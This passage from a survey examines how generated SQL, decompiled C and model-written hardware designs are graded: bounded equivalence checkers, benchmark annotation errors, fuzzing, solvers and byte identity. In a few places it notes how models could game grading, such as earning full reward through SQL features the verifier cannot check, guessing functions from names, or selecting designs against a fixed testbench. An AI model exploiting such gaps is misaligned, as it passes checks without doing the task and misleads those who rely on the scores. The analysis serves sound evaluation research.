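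Tools that prove equivalence for databases of any size therefore support only part of SQL, and they usually can't produce counterexamples. Bounded checkers support more of SQL and do produce counterexamples. *Bound to be Complete* (2026) combined the two kinds of tool to label 997 pairs of queries based on the Spider benchmark. It accepted "equivalent" from tools that prove equivalence and "not equivalent" from tools that refute it.

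### Sets, bags and lists

The grader also has to decide what counts as the same result. A *set* comparison ignores row order and repeated rows, a *bag* comparison counts repeats but ignores order, and a *list* comparison requires the same rows in the same order.

| Comparison | 5, 5, 7 and 5, 7 | 5, 5, 7 and 7, 5, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Set | Same | Same |
| Bag | Different | Same |
| List | Different | Different |

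BIRD compares query results as sets, so it can't tell `SELECT age` from `SELECT DISTINCT age`, which removes repeats. Renggli, Ilyas and Rekatsinas (2025) argue in *Fundamental Challenges in Evaluating Text2SQL Solutions and Detecting Their Limitations* that this amounts to treating both readings as equally likely, however the question is worded. Set comparison does catch the same mistake inside a count, because `COUNT(id)` and `COUNT(DISTINCT id)` return different numbers when IDs repeat.

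A rule for comparing query results is easy to apply inconsistently. Klopfenstein and colleagues say that SpotIt follows BIRD in comparing results as sets, which ignores repeated rows, but in one of their published counterexamples the results differ only in a repeated row.

The right way to compare results depends on the question. Zhu and Choi used list comparison for questions such as "List the product ID of the top five products, by descending order". For a request to list any two of an author's papers, they changed the gold query to return all the papers and accepted any two rows of the result. This is refinement, because the reference now allows several results and the candidate must return one of them.

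Ties need the same treatment. If two comments share the highest score, a query that sorts by score and keeps one row may return either. SpotIt found a database on which the gold and generated queries returned different comments for this reason, and counted the difference as an error by the model. Zhu and Choi changed such gold queries to return every tied row when the question asked for all of them.

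*ParSEval*, a grading tool by Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), lets users switch between set and bag comparison and see how the scores change.

### What SpotIt did to BIRD's scores

Klopfenstein and colleagues applied SpotIt to ten systems from BIRD's leaderboard, all now old. They extended VeriEQL to handle dates and text more precisely, which raised its coverage of the leading system's passing queries from 85% to 95%. They then checked every query that had passed BIRD's test, with K up to 5. SpotIt found counterexamples in under 4 seconds on average for every system. Raising K from 1 to 2 exposed many more differences in the leading system's queries, but raising it beyond 3 exposed few more.

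SpotIt also tried each counterexample on the other systems' answers to the same question. The table shows the five systems that led under BIRD's test:

| System | BIRD's test | Rank | SpotIt | Rank | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSC-SQL (32B) | 71.32% | 1 | 57.82% | 4 | 13.5 |
| GenaSQL-2 | 70.53% | 2 | 59.13% | 1 | 11.4 |
| Alpha-SQL | 69.36% | 3 | 55.02% | 6 | 14.3 |
| GenaSQL-1 | 69.23% | 4 | 59.00% | 2 | 10.2 |
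| CSC-SQL (7B) | 69.17% | 5 | 57.95% | 3 | 11.2 |

All ten systems' scores fell, by 10.2 to 14.3 percentage points. SpotIt found that 207 of the top-scoring system's 1,094 passing queries, or about 19%, were not equivalent to the gold queries.

The new scores are still upper bounds on agreement with the gold queries, because a query keeps its pass if SpotIt doesn't support it or runs out of time. Unsupported features include ranking functions such as `RANK` and queries that refer to themselves. The new ranking is also uncertain, because about 56 of the leader's passing queries were unsupported and its new score differs from GenaSQL-2's by only 20 questions.

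SpotIt supports a much smaller share of harder queries. Klopfenstein and colleagues also tested GPT-5, now an old model, on 135 questions from Spider 2.0. SpotIt lowered GPT-5's score from 42.2% to 36.3%, but supported only about half of the model's passing queries.

### When the gold query is at fault

A counterexample shows that two queries differ, but not which one is wrong. On 36 questions, all ten systems wrote queries that passed BIRD's test but that SpotIt then showed to differ from the gold query. Klopfenstein and colleagues reviewed these questions by hand and found that the gold query was wrong in 31, the question was ambiguous in 3, and the generated queries were wrong in 2.

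One of their examples asks for the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. In the data, both "-" and "+-" mean a normal result. The gold query contains this condition:

```sql
WHERE T2.rnp != '-' OR '+-'
```

The database treats the text "+-" on its own as false, so the gold query's condition excludes only "-". SpotIt's counterexample has one patient, whose result is "+-". The gold query wrongly returns that patient's birthday, and the generated query correctly returns nothing. On BIRD's test database, both queries return the same date.

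Klopfenstein and colleagues also examined a random sample of 50 of the leader's separated queries. The main problem was the generated query in 26% of them, an ambiguous question in 10%, and the gold query in the remaining 64%. If the sample is representative, only about 3.5 of the 13.5 points the leader lost came from its own mistakes. SpotIt's lower scores are therefore better evidence of flaws in the benchmark than of flaws in the systems.

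In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) found at least one error in 263 of the 498 questions (52.8%) in Mini-Dev, a subset of BIRD's development set. Their count includes errors in the questions themselves, the notes that explain special terms, and the gold queries. For example, one note equated grades 1 through 12 with "K-12", which also includes kindergarten. The most common errors came from misunderstanding the database, such as adding up rows without noticing that a join had repeated them.

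To see how much the errors affected scores, Jin and Zhu checked 100 random questions from the development set, corrected 48 and reran 16 systems. One system, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first, while others fell by up to nine places. The ranking on the original 100 questions was close to that on the full development set (a rank correlation of 0.85, where 1 means the same order), but its correlation with the ranking on the corrected version was only 0.32. A sample of 100 questions is too small to settle the order of similar systems, but the change in CHESS's score is large.

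The corrections also dealt with coincidental passes. One gold query looked for the slowest lap in a race by sorting lap times as text, which puts "11:00" before "2:05". The mistake did not change the result on the existing data, so Jin and Zhu corrected the query and added a lap of just over 11 minutes. They added or changed data for six questions in this way. Unlike a bounded check, a better test database works with any SQL feature the database supports, but each added row catches only the mistakes it was designed for.

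BIRD has been corrected several times, so scores from different versions aren't directly comparable. A cleaner development set, released in September 2023, raised GPT-4's score from 46.35% to 49.15%. BIRD (2025) revised questions, notes and gold queries again in November 2025, after SpotIt's evaluation. *MCI-SQL* (2026) describes a separate review that corrected 412 development questions, most often by changing only the SQL.

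### Limiting the search to realistic data

Some of SpotIt's counterexamples could never occur in practice. One question asks for a football team's average speed of play. The generated query uses `AVG(speed)`, which skips missing values, while the gold query divides the sum of the speeds by the number of rows. The two queries give different results only if a speed is missing, and BIRD's database has no missing speeds.

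*SpotIt+* (Tremante, Klopfenstein and colleagues, 2026) narrows the input domain to exclude such cases. The tool searches BIRD's example databases for rules, such as the range of a number, a fixed list of categories or a column with no missing values. A language model then classifies each rule as likely or unlikely to hold for other data. It kept 1,916 of the 6,264 rules.

The leader scored 60.10% without these rules and 63.43% with them, which put it in second place. Across the ten systems, scores with the rules were 6.1 to 8.8 points below those from BIRD's own test, so the rules removed many, but not most, of the differences.

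Rules that are too strict can hide real differences between queries. One question asks about districts where the average income is above 8,000 and at most 9,000. The gold query uses `BETWEEN 8000 AND 9000`, which wrongly includes 8,000. Incomes in the example database run from 8,110 to 12,541, so a rule limiting them to that range would exclude the 8,000 needed for a counterexample. The language model relaxed the rule, and SpotIt+ found the error.

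Another pair of queries gives different results only when a racing driver's nationality is missing. Every driver in the example database has a nationality listed, but the final rules allow it to be missing, so SpotIt+ reports a difference. Whether that difference should count depends on what data the query will have to handle, and the example database isn't enough to determine that.

### Using the check as a training reward

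Execution accuracy is also a common reward for training text-to-SQL models. Zhu and Choi used VeriEQL to examine these rewards during 300 steps of training Kimi-K2.6. On average, VeriEQL refuted 32.8% of the queries that had earned a reward, and the share didn't fall as the model improved. The training used gold queries that experts had checked, so faulty references probably explain fewer of these refutations than in SpotIt's results.

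Zhu and Choi then reduced the reward for refuted queries by a penalty, β:

| Same result on the test database? | VeriEQL's verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No | Not needed | 0 |
| Yes | Different | 1 − β |
| Yes | Equivalent up to the bound | 1 |
| Yes | No verdict | 1 |

Refuted queries still earn part of the reward because VeriEQL doesn't handle all of SQL reliably. But queries without a verdict earn the full reward, so a model could gain by using features that VeriEQL doesn't support.

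Correcting the gold queries mattered more than changing the reward. Zhu and Choi had experts check about 2,500 of BIRD's training questions, and 61% needed a correction. On two corrected versions of Mini-Dev, Qwen3-235B had 11% and 16% higher accuracy when trained on the corrected set than when trained on BIRD's original data. Models also copy the annotators' mistakes. One model trained on uncorrected data used `DISTINCT` correctly in only 5 of the 30 problems that needed it.

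With the corrected data alone, Kimi-K2.6 scored 3% to 4% below human experts. It closed the gap after Zhu and Choi changed the reward for refuted queries and penalized the model for ignoring the notes supplied with a question. When it chose among 16 attempts per question, it scored 94.2% and 93.0% on the two versions of Mini-Dev. The human score, 92.96%, comes from a different set of BIRD questions, so the comparison is approximate.

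### Looser grading by language models

SpotIt makes grading stricter, but some companies want more lenient grading. Zeng and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft, propose using a language model to judge *weak equivalence*. Two queries are weakly equivalent if they will most likely return the same results in practical use, or if trivial edits would make them equivalent. Zeng and colleagues argue that in business software, rejecting a useful query can do more harm than accepting one with a minor flaw. Their judge can also accept harmless differences that execution accuracy may penalize, such as a different column order.

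The judge model's verdict can change from one run to the next, so Zeng and colleagues run the model several times. This makes the verdict more stable but doesn't correct a mistake that the model makes every time.

Arif and Singh (2026), in *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems*, grade queries without a gold query as the reference. Their grader, STEF, compares the question with the generated query and gives a score from 0 to 100. It can monitor a system in daily use, where nobody has written gold queries, and a faulty gold query can't distort its scores. But STEF has no access to the database, and it instructs the model that judges the query to assume that every table and column exists. A query that refers to a nonexistent column could therefore score well even though it would fail to run.

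A bounded check can also help without a gold query. *VeriPIE* (2026) describes a system that generates several queries for a question and uses SpotIt's method to find differences between those that return the same result on one database. The system falls back on the ordinary results if the check is inconclusive. Like other methods that compare candidates, it can't detect a mistake that every candidate shares.

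Counterexamples also make a judge's task easier when there is a gold query. A person or model can look at a few rows of data and decide which result answers the question, instead of comparing two long queries. For the protein question, the judge only has to decide whether a patient with the normal result "+-" belongs in a list of patients with abnormal results. The patient doesn't, so the gold query is wrong, and the grader can correct it before scoring any systems.

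## Grading decompiled code

A gold query can be wrong because it is a person's interpretation of a question. *Decompilation*, the recovery of readable source code from a compiled program, avoids this problem because the goal is to describe what the program does, whether or not its author intended it. The reference is the *binary*, the file of machine code that the processor runs. The candidate is the recovered source code, usually in C, which a grader recompiles and compares with the binary.

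Security analysts use decompilers to study malware and to look for vulnerabilities in programs that come without source code. *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (Abusabha and Hwang, 2026) explains that compilation discards information such as variable types and control structures. Many different source programs can therefore correspond to one binary. Conventional decompilers such as Ghidra and Hex-Rays apply fixed rules. Where they can't identify something, they leave a visible placeholder, such as `undefined4` for four bytes of unknown type. Language models either rewrite this output or work directly from the machine code, and their code usually looks as if a person wrote it.

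A binary is a better reference than a C program when signed overflow occurs, because C leaves the behavior undefined and the binary has a definite result for the candidate to match.

Researchers usually test decompilers on functions whose source they already have, so they can also compare the candidate with the original source. Kohli, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, counted 53 different measures in 22 papers, including several that compare the text or structure of the two programs. A candidate with one wrong constant would score well on those. Five criteria come closer to grading behavior:

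| Criterion | What the grader requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Recompilability | The candidate compiles | Ignores what the code does |
| Re-executability | The candidate passes the supplied tests | Misses faults on other inputs |
| Agreement on fuzzed inputs | The results match on automatically generated inputs | Misses faults that those inputs don't trigger |
| Symbolic comparison | A solver finds no input on which the results differ | Often runs out of time |
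| Byte identity | Recompiling gives the same machine code | Rejects correct variants and needs the original compiler |

### Code that compiles

Whether decompiled code recompiles can depend on details that have little to do with how well the decompiler analyzed the binary. In *Decaf*, Shypula, Bastani and Schwartz (2026) ran Ghidra on a sample of 1,000 optimized C functions, and only 39.5% of the results compiled. When they changed Ghidra's export to include declarations of the types, functions and global variables each function uses, the share that compiled rose to 92.8%, and the share that passed the tests rose from 34.2% to 80.3%.

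Code that compiles can still be wrong most of the time. In *Evaluating Neural Decompilation of Dart AOT Binaries* by Abualazm, Aboelhassan and Wassal (2026), small models decompiled programs written in Dart, a language for building apps. Of their outputs that compiled, 21% to 23% passed the tests.

Even tests may reward a model for guessing what a function does from its name instead of decompiling it. A model that sees a name like `isPalindrome` can write the function without understanding the machine code. When Abualazm and colleagues removed function names and similar cues from the input, the number of tasks solved fell from 42 to 7 out of 154. Malware authors usually remove such names, so a grader should remove them too.

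### A candidate that passes every test

Liu, Raff and Micinski (2026), in *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less*, show how a wrong candidate can pass its tests. Their example, `decode6`, converts a position v in a sequence into coordinates on a grid. The grid consists of vertical bands six columns wide, followed by a last band that can have a different width. The candidate comes from SK2Decompile, a system that rewrites Hex-Rays output. Slightly adapted, the two versions are:

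```c
// reference
long D = 6;
long col = v / (height * 6);
long last = (width - 4) / 6;
if (col >= last) { col = last; D = width - last * 6; }
long w = v - col * height * 6;
*x = col * 6 + w % D;
*y = height - 1 - w / D;

// candidate
long r = 6;
long col = v / (height * r);
long last = (width - 4) / r;
if (col >= last) { col = last; r = width - last * r; }
long w = v - col * height * r;
*x = col * r + w % r;
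*y = height - 1 - w / r;
```

The reference uses D for the width of the current band and the constant 6 for the width of the bands before it. The candidate uses r for both. The difference matters only when the position falls in the last band, where r changes.

When v = 100, width = 16 and height = 8, each ordinary band has 6 × 8 = 48 cells, so the first two bands use up 96 positions and the last band is 4 columns wide. The reference calculates w = 100 − 96 = 4, which gives x = 12 + 0 = 12 and y = 7 − 1 = 6. The candidate has already changed r to 4, so it calculates w = 100 − 2 × 8 × 4 = 36. It returns x = 8 and y = 7 − 9 = −2, which is outside the grid.

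The function comes with ten tests, none of which reaches the last band, so the candidate passes them all. It matched the reference on only 70 of 100 generated inputs. If the ten tests had been a random sample of those inputs, the candidate would have had less than a 3% chance of passing them all.

A second model, LLM4Decompile, made a different mistake by replacing the test `col >= last` with `v >= last * height * 6`, which is equivalent in ordinary arithmetic but can overflow. The error appears, for example, when the width is ten billion and the height is one billion. A user who never needs such a large grid could exclude it from the input domain, but that would not help the first candidate, which fails on a grid of 16 by 8.

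### How Decompile-Diverge finds differences

Liu and colleagues found these errors with Decompile-Diverge, a tool that automates differential testing for decompiled functions. It works in four steps:

1. It writes a driver that turns the bytes of a file into arguments for the function.
2. A *fuzzer*, a program that repeatedly modifies inputs and keeps those that reach new code, runs the reference through this driver. The inputs it keeps become the test set, before the tool has run any candidate.
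3. The tool substitutes the candidate for the reference and runs it on the same inputs.
4. It compares the return values, the data written to output buffers and the global variables. A separate build with a sanitizer detects crashes and hangs.

The comparison ignores the addresses where data is stored, since recompiling the program can change them. For functions from real projects, the tool counts a difference only if it appears again in four more runs of both versions. This avoids false alarms from uninitialized memory.

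Liu and colleagues first used three common collections of functions that come with their own tests. Of the 12,133 candidates that passed every supplied test, 4.9% differed from the reference on a fuzzed input. About three quarters of those that differed returned or stored a wrong value without crashing. Nova had the highest rate of any single system, 13% on one collection. However, 1.2% of the candidates scored by both methods failed a supplied test but matched the reference on every fuzzed input, so a grader should run both.

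The tool labels a candidate "matched" if it finds no difference. The matched rate is an upper bound on the share of correct candidates, since a candidate may fail on an input the fuzzer never generated or in data the tool doesn't compare. For functions from real projects on GitHub, the inputs reached 82% of the reference's branches on average. The method can also miss errors in code that exists only in the candidate, because the fuzzer looks for new branches in the reference and doesn't search for inputs that trigger an extra condition a model invented.

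### When more code compiles and less of it is right

Liu and colleagues then tested the systems on 291 library functions from GitHub that had no tests of their own. The table shows some of the results as shares of all 291 functions:

| System | Input | Compiles | Matched | Differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghidra | Machine code | 75% | 74% | 1% |
| LLM4Decompile | Ghidra's output | 90% | 62% | 28% |
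| Hex-Rays | Machine code | 81% | 78% | 3% |
| GLM-5.2 | Hex-Rays output | 80% | 71% | 9% |
| SK2Decompile | Hex-Rays output | 41% | 32% | 9% |
| GLM-5.2 | Machine code | 41% | 28% | 13% |

Grading by recompilability would rank LLM4Decompile first, well ahead of Ghidra, even though Ghidra's output matched the reference more often. When Ghidra's code compiled, it matched about 98% of the time, compared with about 69% for LLM4Decompile. Ghidra's failures therefore usually show up as compiler errors, while LLM4Decompile often produces code that runs but is wrong.

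LLM4Decompile is a 2024 model, so its score is weak evidence of how the best current models would do. GLM-5.2 is much newer and stayed closer to Hex-Rays, but it still lowered the matched rate by 7 points.

The rewriting also helped in some cases. LLM4Decompile matched 42 functions that Ghidra did not, though it missed 77 that Ghidra matched. At least one of the two matched on 256 of the 291 functions, or 88%. An analyst could compare both outputs with the binary and keep whichever one matches it.

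Many errors seem to come from replacing placeholders with guesses. Hex-Rays may describe a value only as the four bytes that start 40 bytes into a record. To make this readable, a model has to supply a field name and a type that the binary doesn't contain. Among candidates that compiled, 53% of those with an invented field, type or function call differed from the reference, compared with 20% of the others. This doesn't prove that the inventions cause the errors, because harder functions may lead to more of both. But it fits the results for a version of the DeGPT system that mostly edits Ghidra's output in place. That version removed only 16% of Ghidra's placeholders and other artifacts, and its matched rate was 69%.

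### Vulnerabilities that disappear

Liu and colleagues also tested 287 functions with publicly known vulnerabilities. For each one, they had an input that makes the original crash when a sanitizer is checking for errors. LLM4Decompile produced code that compiled for 183 of the functions, but 25 of those no longer crashed on the input. Ghidra's output compiled for only 85 functions, but all of them still crashed. GLM-5.2, working directly from machine code, produced code that compiled for 66 functions, and 11 of those no longer crashed.

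A decompiled candidate may have a wider integer type, a different constant or an extra check that the binary lacks. If the difference removes a vulnerability, an analyst who tests the candidate could wrongly conclude that the original program is safe. Someone replacing the program might welcome the change, but an analyst needs to see the vulnerability.

If a binary crashes on some input and the decompiled code returns normally, a plain refinement check against the original C source would usually miss the difference. Most such crashes come from undefined behavior in the source, where refinement accepts any result. A grader of decompiled code has to count the missing crash as a difference, because the purpose of decompiling is to find out what the binary does.

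LLM4Decompile still matched more of the vulnerable functions than Ghidra (38% versus 27%) because so little of Ghidra's output compiled. LLM4Decompile's output is useful if the analyst confirms any conclusion on the original binary.

### Using a solver to find and repair errors

Fuzzing can miss errors that depend on a narrow range of values. Hu, Wang and Leach (2026), in *Revisiting Re-executability*, give the example of a function that checks whether a request stays within a buffer. These two versions show the problem, with all numbers as unsigned 32-bit integers:

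```c
// reference
return offset <= capacity && length <= capacity - offset;

// candidate
return offset + length <= capacity;
```

When the buffer's capacity is 64 bytes, the offset is 16 and the length is 4,294,967,280, the candidate's sum of offset and length wraps around to 0. The candidate therefore accepts a request that the reference rejects.

Hu and colleagues built SymDec to find inputs on which decompiled code and the original program give different results, and to use those inputs to repair the code. A language model starts from Ghidra's output and revises it until it compiles and passes ten tests. SymDec then runs the original and recompiled binaries symbolically and uses a solver to search for such an input. It runs both binaries normally on any input the solver finds, which rules out false alarms caused by errors in its model of the processor or memory. If the difference is real,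 SymDec gives the language model the input and both results, and the model revises the code again.

The evaluation used 120 functions, each compiled for two processor types at four optimization levels, giving 960 tasks. The solver found confirmed differences in 4.5% of the first candidates to pass all ten tests, while fuzzing found them in 2.4%. The fuzzer had two minutes per candidate and the solver had one minute to explore each binary, so a longer fuzzing run might have narrowed the gap.

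By the end of the repair process, 97.2% of the tasks had a candidate that passed the tests. For 56.5% of the tasks, the solver also completed its comparison and found no difference. For about 40%, a candidate passed the tests but the comparison was inconclusive, usually because it reached a time or resource limit. The final success rate could therefore be anywhere from 56.5% to about 96%. Even a completed comparison covers only buffers of limited size, and it doesn't cover functions that depend on files, global variables or several threads.

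To measure the value of the feedback, Hu and colleagues took candidates that compiled but failed at least one test and gave the model one chance to fix each of them:

| Feedback | Passed all ten tests | Still had a confirmed difference |
|---|---|---|
| Failed tests | 90.1% | 11.3% |
| Failed tests and fuzzing | 90.7% | 9.3% |
| Failed tests and solver | 93.3% | 6.3% |

The improvement in the pass rate is modest, given that repeated runs had a standard deviation of up to 2 points. The last column is more informative about behavior because it includes errors the ten tests missed. For that column, a language model proposed counterexamples and the researchers confirmed them by running the code.

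### Byte-for-byte identity

If the candidate recompiles to exactly the same machine code as the reference, the grader needs no tests or solver. Video game enthusiasts have long used this criterion, called *matching*, to recover the source code of old games. Lewis used Claude Opus 4.5, now an old model, to decompile the 1999 game Snowboard Kids 2 and expected that about 79% of its functions could be matched (*The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude*).

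Shypula and colleagues use byte identity to choose among candidates. Their system, Decaf, generates 32 candidates for each function and recompiles them all. If one is identical to the reference, Decaf returns it. Otherwise, a second model estimates which candidate is most likely to be equivalent. The following results are for 1,000 optimized functions whose names had been removed:

| Method | Passes the tests | Byte-identical |
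|---|---|---|
| Ghidra with added declarations | 80.3% | 40.8% |
| Decaf, one candidate | 59.1% | 38.0% |
| Decaf, best of 32 candidates | 83.9% | 70.9% |

Decaf scores only slightly higher than Ghidra on the tests, but far more of its output is byte-identical, so an analyst can rely on far more of it without further checks. The 13-point gap between Decaf's test score and its byte-identity score includes both correct variants and errors that the tests missed, and these figures don't show how many there are of each.

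Byte identity depends on having the right compiler. The original functions had been compiled with GCC. When Shypula and colleagues recompiled Decaf's candidates with Clang, another C compiler, the share that were byte-identical to their references fell from 70.9% to zero, even though the source code hadn't changed. In the broader comparison by Kohli and colleagues, which covered nine processor architectures, the best system's code passed the tests 58% of the time but was byte-identical only 22% of the time.

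A near match is harder to interpret. In one case, two of Decaf's candidates were equally far from the reference in bytes, but only one was correct. *Echo* (Bi, Fang et al., 2026) compared about 30,000 candidates with their references and found that those with more similar machine code were generally more likely to pass the tests. But a small difference in control flow can change which registers the compiler uses throughout a function and so produce many mismatches.

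Bi and colleagues' system, Echo, uses the remaining mismatches to improve the candidate. For example, if the candidate extends a byte as a signed number where the reference extends it as an unsigned one, a variable probably has the wrong type. Echo also searches for compiler settings, because an analyst often doesn't know the original ones. It exactly matched 22 of 62 functions from the Mirai malware. GPT-5.6-Luna matched 8 with 20 attempts per function, though Echo could query its own small model up to 200 times. Byte identity is especially useful for malware, which comes without tests and is dangerous to run.

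Graders also differ in what they count as identical. The addresses of functions and global variables change when a program is linked, so Decaf ignores those addresses when it compares machine code. A candidate that calls the wrong function could therefore pass if the rest of its machine code matches. Echo also ignores the addresses, but checks that each call goes to the right function.

An exact match also holds only for code built with that compiler. Suppose the original program adds two unsigned integers and the candidate declares them as signed. Both additions may compile to the same instruction, so the candidate passes. But signed overflow is undefined in C, so another compiler could translate the candidate differently. Anyone moving the recovered code to a new system should therefore check it again after compiling it there.

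### Training rewards that ignore behavior

Training methods may explain some of these errors. LLM4Decompile learned to predict the original source code one token at a time. Liu and colleagues point out that this rewards output that resembles the original text, without checking what the code does.

SK2Decompile's training goes further but still doesn't run the code. The system first recovers a program's structure with placeholder names, then chooses readable names. The reward for the structure is

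r = 0 if the code doesn't compile, and r = 1 + |G ∩ R| / |G ∪ R| if it does,

where G is the set of placeholders in the generated code and R is the set in the original. If the candidate compiles and has 8 of the original's 9 placeholders and no others, its reward is 1 + 8/9 ≈ 1.89. The reward stays the same if the candidate adds two numbers where the original subtracts them. A separate reward for the names measures their similarity to those in the original source. The *SK2Decompile* (2025) paper mentions unit tests as a possible alternative.

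AutoDecompiler, described in *Binary Decompilation LLM with Feedback-Driven Multi-Turn Refinement* (2026), does include behavior in its reward. The training process compiles each candidate and runs it on test inputs. Code that doesn't compile gets the lowest reward, and code that crashes or runs too long gets a smaller penalty. The model was still unreliable on unfamiliar code. In Liu and colleagues' test on GitHub functions, only 7% of its output compiled and 2% matched. Real projects define many of their own types, which are rare in the short functions common in decompilation benchmarks.

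A reward can also put correctness ahead of readability. *Statistical Analysis of Executability and Program Equivalence in Decompilation* (Yoda, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes D-LiFT, a system that checks each candidate with a compiler and symbolic execution, and scores its readability only if it passes. A model trained this way gets no reward for readability if the check finds that the code's behavior has changed.

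## Checking hardware designs written by language models

Chip makers compared new designs with trusted ones long before language models began writing hardware designs. A company can send out a fix for faulty software, but it usually can't change a circuit after manufacture. In 1994, a fault in the division circuit of Intel's Pentium processor cost the company about $475 million.

Engineers usually describe a digital circuit at the *register-transfer level* (RTL), most often in the language Verilog. Registers are small memories that update when the chip's clock ticks. An RTL design defines how to compute each register's next value and each output from the current register values and inputs. A synthesis program then turns the RTL into a *netlist*, which lists logic gates and the wires between them.

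Every register and wire has a fixed width, so a circuit has finitely many inputs and states, and the equivalence of two circuits is always decidable in principle. The tools for checking equivalence are also mature. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers routinely use equivalence checking to compare two RTL versions or RTL with its netlist, and to validate late changes to a design.

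### Joining two circuits

The simplest circuits are *combinational*, which means they have no memory, so their outputs depend only on the current inputs. To compare two of them, a checker connects both to the same inputs and compares each pair of outputs. It combines the comparisons into one signal, which is 1 if every pair matches and 0 otherwise. The joined circuit is called a *miter*. A SAT solver, which handles formulas made of true-or-false variables, then searches for an input that makes the signal 0, much as the SMT solver did for the two Java functions.

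A half adder, for example, adds two bits, a and b, and returns a sum bit s and a carry bit c. The reference calculates s as the exclusive or of a and b, and c as "a and b". Suppose the candidate uses an ordinary "or" for s:

| a | b | Reference (c, s) | Candidate (c, s) | Match signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |

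The solver finds the last row, where the candidate returns binary 11, or 3, for 1 + 1.

### Circuits with memory

A *sequential* circuit has registers, so its outputs can also depend on earlier inputs. If each register in the candidate corresponds to one in the reference, the checker can treat the current register values as extra inputs and the next values as extra outputs. This turns the problem into a combinational one. The method works well for comparing RTL with its netlist, because synthesis usually keeps the registers.

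It can fail on a design that a model has written independently. In this example, n is a four-bit register and the only output. The lines run at every clock tick, and the arrow `<=` assigns a value, except in the candidate's `n >= 9`, which is an ordinary comparison:

```verilog
// reference                      // candidate
if (reset)        n <= 0;         if (reset)        n <= 0;
else if (n == 9)  n <= 0;         else if (n >= 9)  n <= 0;
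else              n <= n + 1;     else              n <= n + 1;
```

Both circuits count from 0 to 9 and start again. But if the checker allows them to start from any matching register values, the solver can start both at n = 12, and then the reference goes to 13 and the candidate goes to 0. Neither circuit reaches 12 after a reset, so this isn't a real counterexample.

A sequential check avoids the problem by considering several clock cycles. One common method, *k-induction*, has two parts:

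1. **Start.** After a reset, the outputs agree for the first k cycles.
2. **Step.** If the outputs agree for any k cycles in a row, they also agree in the next one.

With k = 1, the step still fails at n = 12. With k = 2, it succeeds, because circuits that start at 12 disagree in the second cycle and no longer meet the condition. The only value above 9 that still meets it is 15, and from there both circuits go to 0 and continue to agree. The proof therefore covers runs of any length.

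The first part of the proof catches a wrong reset. If the candidate reset n to 1, the outputs would differ in the first cycle. On its own, this part is only a bounded check.

Some circuits have no reset, so the checker has no defined states to start from. Khosh Solat, Hassan and colleagues (2026) dropped 26 of 156 problems from an experiment for this reason, according to their research proposal.

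### When strict agreement rejects a good design

Suppose the reference multiplies two numbers in one clock cycle, while the candidate splits the work into two shorter steps and returns the same product one cycle later. The shorter steps can allow a faster clock, but a check that compares the outputs in every cycle will reject the candidate. A *transactional* check instead compares each result when it is due. Someone still has to decide how much delay is acceptable, because the rest of the chip may read the output before it is ready.

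Another harmless difference is how a circuit encodes its state. A traffic-light controller could store its three states as 00, 01 and 10, or as 001, 010 and 100. The lights behave the same, but the registers don't correspond one to one. A sequential check compares only the lights, so it can accept both designs. However, it may need to establish that 01 in one circuit corresponds to 010 in the other, and it may be inconclusive if it can't.

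The reference also defines behavior that the written specification leaves open. Tan, Meng and Lyu (2026), in *Bridging the Semantic Gap from Natural Language Specifications to RTL*, give the example of a divider whose description doesn't say what to return when the divisor is 0. They had a model write ten designs for each of five tasks. For each task, the ten designs showed between 4 and 9 different behaviors, and at most 6 passed the official tests.

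When Tan and colleagues added explicit rules about timing and special cases to the descriptions, the number of behaviors fell to between 1 and 3, and between 5 and 10 designs passed. After one round of corrections based on counterexamples, all ten passed on every task. Some of the original failures were ordinary bugs, so it is unclear how many of the rejected designs were reasonable readings of the description. Still, the results show that a grader should either specify such details or accept designs that handle them differently. In Verilog, the reference can mark an output that may take any value with `x`, the symbol for an unknown value, and some checkers can then accept either 0 or 1.

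A candidate can fail because it follows the documentation and the reference doesn't. *Verify the Verifier* (2026) reports that in three of the designs it examined, the reference RTL didn't implement some documented requirements.

### How much simulation misses

In most benchmarks for model-written hardware, a program called a *testbench* simulates the design on chosen inputs and compares its outputs with the expected ones. VerilogEval, one of the most widely used, has 156 tasks with fixed test inputs and no longer separates strong systems. Zheng and colleagues report that a system called VeriTrace, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, passed every task in VerilogEval's second version. VeriTrace used the supplied testbench to decide which repairs to keep, so its score doesn't show how the designs behave on other inputs.

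Even a carefully built testbench can miss many faults. *QiMeng-CodeV-R1* (2025) describes an experiment in which a language model inserted subtle errors into sequential circuits. An automatically generated testbench caught 65% of the errors and rejected correct code in 0.3% of cases. A testbench written by DeepSeek-V3 caught 40% and rejected correct code in 7.6% of cases.

Several benchmarks therefore add formal checks. *RealBench* (2025) combines an equivalence check with testbenches that run every line of the reference. *VeriInteresting* (2026) describes VeriThoughts, which uses the open-source tool Yosys to compare each design with its reference. FormalEval, a grading tool published in 2025, uses sequential equivalence checking. It returns either a proof or a counterexample, which a model can use to improve its design.

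*RTL-BenchLS* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of more than 17,000 tasks, many of them created without written specifications. In these tasks, an agent describes an existing circuit under a length limit and without hardware code, then tries to rebuild it from the description. A formal tool compares the result with the original. To check the graders, the researchers planted faults in the references and confirmed that the testbenches or formal tools could detect them. Some specifications of complete projects allow several valid designs, so the agent also receives the exact configuration it must build.

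### NotSoTiny

*NotSoTiny* (Ghorab, Alberti-Binimelis and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest comparison of simulation and formal checking. Its 1,114 tasks use designs from Tiny Tapeout, a program that manufactures many people's small circuits together on shared chips. In each task, a model must write a module that has been removed from a design, using only the remaining modules as a guide. The tasks average 118 lines of code.

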